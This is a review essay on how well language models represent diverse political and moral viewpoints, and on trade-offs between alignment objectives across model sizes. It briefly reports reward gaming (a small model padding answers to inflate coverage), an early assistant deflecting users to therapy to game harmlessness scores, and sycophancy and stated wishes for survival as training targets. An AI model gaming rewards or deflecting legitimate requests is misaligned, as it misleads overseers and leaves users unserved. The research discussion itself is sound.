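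Models that are told a person's party follow the party line too closely. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans. The table compares the simulated answers with the human ones on 14 questions about topics such as climate policy and taxes. A value of 1 means they matched.

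| Measure, relative to people | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model of the three, did worst on every measure. Bang and colleagues conclude that the failure "does not ease with scale". The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, these results don't suggest that a more capable model will represent the distance between parties accurately without help.

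Telling a model to vary its answers, or sampling them more randomly, weakens the correlations between issues. But it is a poor remedy because it also makes the same persona answer the same question less consistently. With these methods, Qwen's answers were only 33–59% as stable over repeated questioning as those of people asked twice, ten days apart.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its party. They also adjusted the answers to match each party's published totals. On Qwen, the resulting answers were almost as stable as human ones and had more realistic correlations than those from ordinary personas adjusted to be equally stable. The improvement on GPT-6.1-Sol was only partial.

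Of the three outcomes, only movement clearly grows with size, and the best evidence for this comes from open model families. Direction seems to improve in some stronger models when the prompt includes a party or examples, but no experiment isolates the effect of size. Amount does not improve consistently. More movement can make a model represent groups less accurately, for example when it already places Democrats and Republicans twice as far apart as they are.

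### Agreement with individuals and fit to the population

A prompt that improves a model's predictions of individuals can make its predictions of the whole population worse. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three commercial models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. They compared a casual prompt with a formal one that presented each person's details as a survey record. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals' answers but moved its overall distribution of answers further from the real one. The distributions for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved.

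A small invented example shows how both can happen at once. Five people say yes to a question and five say no.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for the five who say yes | 3 | 5 |
| Correct predictions for the five who say no | 3 | 2 |
| Correct predictions in total | 6 | 7 |
| Predicted share of yes (real share: 50%) | 50% | 80% |

Prompt A produces two errors in each direction, which cancel out in the total. Prompt B produces only three errors, but all are in the same direction. Prompt B also shows the fairness trade-off on a small scale, because average accuracy rises while predictions get worse for the group that says no.

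Claude's gain in agreement was weaker than the one in this example. Huang and Lee measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they are no more accurate. Averaged over the formal prompts, Claude's kappa rose by 0.046, but its squared error also rose slightly.

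The size of the errors also differed by political group. On whether vaccines are safe, all three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, with errors 1.4 times as large for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.7 times as large for Claude. But these two models erred in opposite directions, so an auditor who tested only one would have been misled about the other. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, while Claude predicted that 34% would disagree, compared with a real figure of 4%.

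### Developers' choices about political personas

Differences in training could produce such contrasts between models of any size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) scored models' written responses to descriptions of government actions that restrict a right, such as detaining suspects without charge, from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). It found no systematic link between size and endorsement in three model families: Qwen 3 (8 to 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion) and Mistral (12 to 123 billion).

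Samway and colleagues also told models to defend either individual rights or government authority. Gemma 3 was highly steerable at all three sizes. When defending government authority, the 27-billion-parameter version scored close to 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. Claude's low steerability score doesn't show that it can't represent people who favor strong government, because its training may have taught it not to endorse restrictions on individual rights under any persona. Consistent with this explanation, Claude was least steerable in English, the language in which its safety training was probably most extensive, although other models were on average most steerable in English.

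This resistance depends on the task. All seven models tested by Bućan and colleagues, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted a hardline authoritarian persona. Bućan and colleagues asked for a one-word rating of each political statement, whereas Samway and colleagues asked for a written judgment about a specific abuse of power. Developers also train models to be even-handed in their ordinary answers, but this training may not affect how a model responds when a user asks for a partisan persona.

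Training a model to represent groups accurately can matter more than its size. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, had models pick the most common answer of various American groups to survey questions. With prompting alone, Llama 3 8B was right 53.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.3%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised Llama's accuracy to 72.3%.

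Training improved the small model by 19 points, more than the 13 points gained by switching to GPT-4.1. The training questions came from the same collection as the test questions. Also, a model rewarded only for the most common answer learns nothing about how many people disagree. Even so, the result suggests that studies that change only the prompt underestimate how well a large commercial model could represent groups if its developer trained it on those groups' answers.

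## Coverage of minority viewpoints in free-text answers

A free-text answer can include several opposing views, while a survey question makes a model choose between options. The lower bound on the error of a shared answer mostly doesn't apply to free text, so one reply could in principle represent every group. But large models' replies represent well under half of the viewpoints people hold, and larger models do not reliably do better.

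### How OvertonBench scores an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench to measure how many of the views on a question an answer represents. They recruited 1,208 Americans, a sample that matches the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 60 questions, 15 are political, on topics such as gun control, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person took three questions and did three things for each:

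1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented that view.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

A clustering algorithm groups people who voted alike, and the number of clusters varies by question. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, so the clusters reflect real disagreement.

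An answer covers a cluster if the members' average rating is at least 4. Coverage is the share of clusters that the answer covers, and a model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. Here are two answers to an invented question with four clusters:

| Cluster's share of people | Rating of answer A | Rating of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
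| 5% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| **Coverage** | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| **Coverage, weighted by people** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Average rating** | 4.11 | 3.99 |

Answer A pleases more people, but answer B has higher coverage because every cluster counts equally. Satisfying the smallest cluster adds 0.25 to coverage but only 0.05 to the population-weighted average. The weighted average therefore gives a developer little reason to satisfy a 5% minority, while coverage gives as much reason to satisfy that minority as to satisfy a cluster containing half the population.

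Coverage also differs from a worst-group score. Raising the worst-served cluster's rating from 1.0 to 3.9 would be a large improvement for its members but wouldn't change coverage.

Because clusters are weighted equally, a cluster of one person counts as much toward the coverage score as a cluster of 50. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the published scores imply that at least eleven of the thirteen clusters for the question on gay conversion therapy had only one member each. A one-person cluster passes if that person gives a 4 or 5, but a larger cluster can fail even if most of its members feel fully represented. For example, if 30 people in a cluster of 50 give a 5 and 20 give a 2, the average is 3.8 and the cluster fails. Part of a coverage score may therefore reflect the reactions of a few people with unusual voting patterns.

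People in larger clusters gave slightly higher ratings on average (the correlation between rating and cluster size was 0.25), so people with rarer views felt somewhat less well represented.

### Coverage by model size

The table gives coverage after a statistical adjustment for how difficult each question was. Developers have published sizes for five of the eight models.

| Model | Parameters | All questions | Political | Values and everyday life |
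|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unpublished | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | Unpublished | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unpublished | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
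| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The overall scores are only weak evidence that larger models do better. The two largest models score highest and Gemma 3 scores lowest, but only Gemma 3's score differs significantly from the average. Llama 3.3 also scores slightly higher than the newer Llama 4 Maverick, which has almost six times as many total parameters, though fewer active ones.

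The models' ranking also depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 ranks first on values and everyday life but last on politics, where it scores below Gemma 3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini had the highest coverage in an earlier version of the benchmark, with 100 people and 30 questions, but it ranks fifth in the full version.

The two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, are the most useful pair for separating the effects of size and training because they share a base model but differ in post-training. R1 has higher coverage on political questions, while V3 has higher coverage across all questions when clusters are weighted by the number of people in them (0.530 against 0.440). Post-training can evidently change coverage by as much as the gap between models of very different sizes.

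None of the eight models is close to the point where serving minorities better would require serving the majority worse. Satisfying only the largest cluster on each question would give a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models score below that. On gun control, o4-mini covered two of the six clusters, together representing 66% of participants, and the other seven models covered none. If a cluster counts as covered when any of the eight models satisfies it, average coverage rises to 0.69, although some of that increase comes from having eight chances to pass a noisy threshold.

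For three newer models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used ratings predicted by Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of human ratings, and only for the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. These results are weak evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human scores, but they calculated it by replacing one model's ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. The correlation between the eight predicted scores and the eight human ones is only about 0.26. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest predicted score but only the seventh-highest human score.

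### Neutrality and even-handedness

An answer can seem politically neutral without representing many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage with results from an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers leaned further toward one party. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

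The explanation they suggest is still plausible. A bland, centrist answer can avoid offending either party but still leave most people feeling that it omits their view. Meta said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, yet Llama 4 Maverick has lower coverage than Llama 3.3 on both sets of questions.

Developers' own tests are mostly about neutrality between two sides. According to AiNews, Anthropic's test gives a model paired prompts from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the two answers have equal depth, accuracy and engagement. Fortune (2025) reported these scores:

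| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

All five models date from 2025, so the scores do not measure today's frontier models. Anthropic has continued to report on political bias and even-handedness, including in a 2026 system card.

Even a current model could score well on such a test and still cover viewpoints poorly. It could write equally thorough answers for liberals and conservatives but leave out four of the six positions that OvertonBench found on gun control. It could also score well by representing both sides equally badly.

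Fortune reported that Anthropic has also asked Claude, in its system prompt, to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. This instruction is closer to what OvertonBench measures, because the benchmark in effect checks this by asking those people.

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. They measured coverage by breaking people's comments into separate claims and checking how many appeared in the models' answers. OvertonBench's questions don't reveal the user's beliefs, so it may overestimate how many views people would encounter in a real conversation.

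The comments came from about 1,200 Reddit threads, and Reddit users are not representative of the population. A peer reviewer also objected that Mundada and colleagues mostly checked whether a view was present and ignored how common it was. OvertonBench's main score also leaves out how common a view is, but its weighted version includes it.

### Training small models to cover more views

Training a model specifically for coverage can raise it considerably. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used Group Relative Policy Optimization to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A "group" here is a set of answers to the same prompt, not a group of people. The algorithm makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its group.

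Each answer consists of a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. A small sentence-comparison model matches each listed perspective to at most one perspective on a reference list. The reward has three parts:

- **Coverage, up to 1.5.** This depends on the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches and rises in steps of 0.3.
- **Uniqueness, up to 0.3.** This depends on the share of listed perspectives that do not repeat one another.
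- **Format, up to 0.2.** This rewards the expected layout.

Suppose the reference list has five perspectives and an answer matches three of them, without repetition and in the right format. The reward is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. Matching a fourth perspective would raise it to 2.0 no matter how few people hold that view, so the reward, like OvertonBench, gives rare and common views equal weight.

Without the uniqueness part, a 3-billion-parameter model gamed the reward by writing longer and longer answers to raise its coverage. But too much weight on uniqueness lowered coverage, so Fu and colleagues kept that weight at a fifth of the weight on coverage.

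The trained models were tested on new situations from the same dataset and on OvertonBench questions. In the first test, another model scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer implies the reference perspectives. "Prompted" means the untrained model was explicitly told to discuss several perspectives.

| Model | Same dataset, prompted | Same dataset, trained | OvertonBench questions, prompted | OvertonBench questions, trained |
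|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

On the first test, even the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5.4. But the trained models had learned from the same kind of reference list, and GPT-5.4 had not. An AI model wrote most of these references and people then reviewed them. Many describe a value, right or duty, such as a "right to leisure". A model can score well by learning to produce such items without learning more about what people think.

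OvertonBench questions are a fairer test because none of the models was trained on them. GPT-5.4 scores highest on these questions, though the trained Qwen3-8B is within 0.013 of it. The two trained 3-billion-parameter models are far apart, at 0.359 and 0.424, and Llama-3.2-3B was already well ahead of Qwen2.5-3B before training. The choice of base model therefore mattered more than training for this pair.

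Fu and colleagues also changed the AI judge's question. In the original benchmark, the judge predicts how well the whole answer would represent a person's view, while in their version it looks for at least one clear perspective in the answer that matches that view. They argue that the original wording favors answers that take a single stance, which would be unfair to a model trained to present many.

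The change makes sense, but the new scores measure something different. Someone who finds their opinion in one sentence of a ten-perspective list might give the answer a 2 for representing them, while the new judge could give it a 4. The trained Qwen3-8B's 0.428 therefore isn't comparable with DeepSeek V3's 0.417, which came from people's ratings under the original definition. Comparisons within the table above are more reliable because the same judge scored every model, but the new definition favors the list-like answers that the training encourages.

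The instruction given to GPT-5.4 may also have limited its coverage. The model was told to provide "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", which are ways of analyzing a topic rather than positions that people hold. An instruction to present the main opinions on each side, including unpopular ones, might have raised its coverage.

The experiment shows that training can make up for much of a difference in size, but it doesn't show that a large model would gain less from the same training. On OvertonBench questions, Qwen3-8B, the largest model trained, gained the most (0.091), while the other three gained between 0.030 and 0.047. Qwen3-8B also belongs to a newer family, so its size may not be the reason. Measuring the effect at frontier scale would require training a model like GPT-5.4 with the same reward.

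### Minority opinions in summaries of public debate

Governments and citizens' assemblies could use language models to summarize thousands of comments, but decision-makers may never see an opinion that the summary omits. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task with 300 opinions on each of ten questions. A small judge model, trained on 3,600 human evaluations, scored each summary on how well it represented each opinion and on its informativeness, neutrality and usefulness for policy.

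Larger models generally wrote better summaries, but the trend was uneven. In the Qwen3 family, overall scores rose from 0.550 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.609 at 32 billion. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored only 0.593. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were about equal, at 0.617 and 0.622.

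To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap in representativeness reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also identified minority opinions automatically, by looking for texts unlike others with the same stance or topic. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so the difference in group size does not explain the result.

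The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Those who considered themselves a minority often expressed common views hesitantly, while the automatic method found people with unusual arguments or experiences, such as using AI to help ferment kombucha. Leaving such details out of a summary of 1,000 opinions is hardly unfair. Some of the gap for hesitant people may also come from the judge, since vague opinions could be hard to match to any summary. The judge's scores correlated only about 0.48 with people's.

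The main analysis does not relate the minority gap to model size, so it doesn't show whether the gap is smaller in larger models. The rise in overall scores doesn't show this either, since an average can rise while a minority gains nothing. The results show only that no model in the test, including the largest, treated self-described minorities equally.

### Breadth across repeated answers

Even if each of a model's answers covers few views, the model could still represent many by giving different answers at different times. Post-training tends to reduce this variety, and two 2026 studies measured how much of the range of human views remains.

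In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) had five models write many reviews of the same books, then compared these with reviews by real readers. They measured coverage of "aspects", which are clusters of similar sentences (for example, about a slow plot), and of "perspectives", which are typical combinations of aspects in a whole review. The table gives the percentage of clusters from the readers' reviews that each model's reviews covered, with a plain prompt and with a different persona for each review.

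| Model | Aspects, plain | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| OLMo2 7B | 59.3 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.4 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 33.8 |

With a plain prompt, the smallest model has the highest coverage at both levels. This may not be a strength, because one review is enough to cover a cluster, so a weak model that writes erratically will cover more clusters by accident.

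Personas raised aspect coverage by only 3 points for OLMo2 1B and 10 for OLMo2 7B, but by 24 to 28 points for the other three models. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models change their answers more when given a persona. Even with personas, no model covered much more than half of the perspectives, while a separate sample of human reviews covered 98%. Rarer aspects also remained underrepresented.

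Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, found no consistent advantage for larger models either. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on listing unusual uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They measured the share of human responses that resembled at least one of the model's outputs. At the more random of two sampling settings, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-32B on all three tasks, for example 0.553 against 0.536 on fan fiction. An equally large sample of other people's writing scored 0.885.

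The gap between the models and people was largest for the most unusual responses. Combining outputs from several models helped, but each added model helped less than the last, and the combined outputs still covered less than the human sample did. The tasks were creative, so these results may not apply to political or moral opinions. If they do, offering people a choice of several models would not be enough to represent the rarest views.

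## Meeting competing objectives at once

An answer that covers every view on a question can be longer, blander or riskier than one that takes a side, so a model that serves more people may do worse on other objectives. Researchers have studied conflicts between objectives for longer than conflicts between groups, and their early results are a major reason to hope that a large model can meet demands that a small one has to trade off against each other.

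### The alignment tax by model size

The hope of meeting competing objectives at once began with research on the alignment tax, a loss in one ability caused by training for another quality such as safety. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest steps to make models helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce large models' performance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied full RLHF to seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and gave them standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

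RLHF lowered the smaller models' average accuracy. It raised the accuracy of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when they saw only the question, and left it about the same when the prompt included solved examples. Programming results followed the same pattern, although a good prompt alone improved the code model slightly more than RLHF did.

In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The alignment tax had looked like an inherent consequence of making models safe, yet it disappeared in the larger models. If it was only a result of limited capacity, other trade-offs might be too. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less performance because they forget less of what they know when they learn something new.

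Almost all the answers that people compared came from 52-billion-parameter models. This favored the largest models, because the reward model was trained on few answers like a small model's. The test questions also had right answers, so the scores would not reflect the loss of variety that post-training causes.

A model can be both harmless and good at trivia. Better memory can resolve a conflict between those two goals, though it can't satisfy groups that want opposite answers.

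Safety training still reduces general ability in newer models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more general ability as training made it safer, and reports that remedies reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes that models need some minimum size to learn complex safety behavior, but that post-training mostly determines how they balance safety against usefulness. Models with the same base but different post-training often differed more from each other than models from unrelated developers did.

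More recently, Canale (2026) measured how much training a model needs to fix a problem without losing other abilities. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, he fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. He counted the training examples each model needed to reach a fixed target while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within two points of where it started. The last column of the table below follows from his fitted curves.

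| Problem | Target | Examples the 0.5B model needs for each one the 72B model needs |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to questions that invite misconceptions | At most 10% | About 185 |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | At most 5% | About 13 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states (sycophancy) | At most 55%, where 50% is chance | About 1.7 |

The first figure is inflated because larger models started closer to the target. When Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error, the advantage of size was much smaller. For the first two problems, the number of examples needed also fell more slowly among the larger models, so a curve fitted to small models would overestimate the drop for larger ones.

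Sycophancy is the problem closest to pluralism, because a steerable model has to distinguish a user who mentions a view from one who asks for an answer based on it. Increasing model size helped least with sycophancy, and the data were too uncertain to classify the trend.

### Weighting helpfulness against harmlessness

A less famous experiment in the 2022 paper is more like group-fair training. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, their name for reward models, on a weighted sum of two losses:

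total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. The objectives conflicted because the helpful answer to some requests, such as one for a robbery plan, is harmful. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons therefore did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

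Giving harmlessness more weight is like the reweighting that group-robust DPO applies to groups, and the resulting loss on the other objective was about a fifth as large in the large model as in the small one. That is encouraging, but the large model was already better at both tasks, so the extra weight may also have improved its harmlessness less. The loss per point of harmlessness gained could therefore have fallen by much less than the loss itself.

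The preference model could also usually identify which objective applied. Bai and colleagues suggest that it first classifies the request and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. A request that indicates its objective is like a prompt that names the group, so this result provides little evidence about cases where groups must share one answer.

The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness data mattered even at 52 billion parameters. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, because refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this.

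### Tracing a frontier with reward weights

A single model represents only one compromise between two objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. To compare compromises, researchers train several models, each to maximize a different weighted sum of the two rewards. One model might use weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. The researchers then plot each model's two scores. A model is on the Pareto frontier if every model that beats it on one objective does worse on the other.

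Training a separate model for every weighting of the objectives takes a lot of compute. One shortcut, known as model soups, trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters in the chosen proportions. Another puts the weighting in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", so that one model can cover the whole trade-off frontier.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, add a worst-case objective to the second shortcut. During training, an adversary shifts toward whichever weights the model currently performs worst on. This is the same game as in group-robust DPO, with sets of weights in place of groups. The method produced the best frontier on most of their tasks, with a tenth of the compute needed to train one model per set of weights. They also found that the difficult weights depend on the objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights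 worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the frontier collapse for humor and helpfulness.

Varying the weights can miss good compromises, as *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) points out. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives. No choice of weights ranks the middle model first, since even at equal weights it gets 0.4 and the others get 0.5. Yet its worst score is 0.4, while the others' is 0. A study that traces its frontier only with weighted sums could therefore overlook the model that a worst-group method would select. A model with enough capacity could answer like the first model half the time and like the third the other half, averaging 0.5 on both objectives, so such gaps should matter less as models grow.

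### What conflicting training pairs do to the frontier

Preference data often contain pairs of answers in which one objective favors the first and another favors the second. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, which has labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 12 to 18% of pairs in HelpSteer, depending on the number of objectives.

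They then built equal-sized training sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and trained Alpaca-7B on them with two DPO-based methods. The frontier fell as the share of conflicts rose. With model soups and 90% conflicts, it fell almost to the model's scores before preference training.

The DPO loss explains why. Let z measure how far training has moved the model toward answer 1 and away from answer 2. If the first objective has weight w and prefers answer 1, and the second prefers answer 2, the combined loss for the pair is

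−w · log σ(z) − (1 − w) · log σ(−z).

The combined loss is smallest when σ(z) = w. At equal weights the best z is 0, which leaves the model where it started. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the best z is about 1.4, a moderate preference for answer 1. Averaging two models that have moved in opposite directions, as model soups can do, has a similar effect, although model soups don't use this loss. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same contradictory pairs has the same optimum.

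Removing the conflicts also has a drawback. Li and colleagues found that frontiers from less conflicting data covered a narrower range. With no conflicts, both objectives label every pair the same way, so changing their weights has little effect. Likewise, a model meant to adopt different groups' views needs to learn from cases where the groups disagree.

The proposed solution is to find a third answer that beats both originals on both objectives. The model generates candidates, criticizes and revises them, and keeps those that score above both originals on its own reward estimates. Training on these answers raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 and 3.0 compared with earlier methods. A larger model should be better at writing such answers, so scale could plausibly ease some conflicts this way. But the method only works when a better answer exists, as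 when a reply can decline a dangerous request and still be useful. On a yes-or-no survey question, no single choice satisfies both sides.

### A better frontier is not a smaller trade-off

Li and colleagues repeated the model-soup test on BeaverTails with LLaMA-2-7B, a stronger model of the same size as Alpaca-7B. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher on both objectives, but its frontier also fell as conflicts increased. Higher scores therefore don't show that a model is less sensitive to conflict, and studies of larger models can easily confuse the two.

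The invented scores below show the difference. Each model has two versions, one trained to favor helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Each cell gives the helpfulness score, then the harmlessness score.

| Model | Version favoring helpfulness | Version favoring harmlessness | Helpfulness lost per point of harmlessness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 / 40 | 50 / 60 | 0.5 |
| Better frontier | 75 / 55 | 65 / 75 | 0.5 |
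| Smaller trade-off | 60 / 40 | 58 / 60 | 0.1 |

The second model scores higher than the original on both objectives, but the same gain in harmlessness still lowers its helpfulness by as much as it did in the original. The frontier law of Cen and colleagues describes this kind of improvement. Only the third model loses less helpfulness for the same gain in harmlessness.

A better trade-off frontier may matter most to users, but a developer deciding whether to use a worst-group objective on the large model still needs to know how much it would reduce performance on other objectives.

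### Ratings from different groups of people

The objectives so far are defined as if everyone meant the same thing by "helpful" and "harmless". In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in total. People who rated the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

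Some of the disagreement correlated with participants' gender, politics and race. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings using DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

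In all three comparisons, the model trained on ratings from the group that judged the original answers more harshly scored better. But GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to all the models, so the scores don't show whether these models served people better. To find out, the researchers would have had to test, for instance, whether Black participants preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings.

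The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference than the choice of group:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The last method did badly at least partly because it discarded most of the data. The comparison between averaging and majority vote is more informative, since both give each answer a single label. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5. The majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the third person's objection. In this experiment, keeping the minority's judgments reduced toxicity overall, so including them did not conflict with safety.

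Ali and colleagues also trained models on two objectives at once:

| DPO training data | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| Emotional awareness ratings | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| Both | −0.159 | +0.084 |

Adding emotional awareness as a second objective shrank the reduction in toxicity by about a third, and the gain in emotional awareness was so small that it could be due to chance. But training on either objective alone improved both, so the two goals hardly conflict. The loss more likely comes from how the training combined the data, and a better method might fix it at any model size.

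The seven models have 1, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The paper pools their results, so its averages can't show whether the larger ones lost less from joint training. It does give each model's MMLU accuracy before and after joint training, which is a small test of the alignment tax. The changes ranged from −1.3 points (the 8B model) to +2.2 points (the 14B model), with no steady trend across sizes. With only 1,000 questions, most of these changes could be noise. Two of the 3B models also scored no better than guessing before joint training, so their accuracy had no real room to fall.

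### Truthfulness and reasoning below and above a critical size

A claim from May 2026 goes further than the alignment tax. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that reasoning and truthfulness conflict in models below a critical size and improve together above it. His evidence comes from 63 base models in 16 families. The measure, which he calls local coupling, compares one model with the next larger one in its family:

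coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score.

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. If the HellaSwag score rises by 10 points, the coupling is −0.2 when the TruthfulQA score falls by 2 points and +0.3 when it rises by 3.

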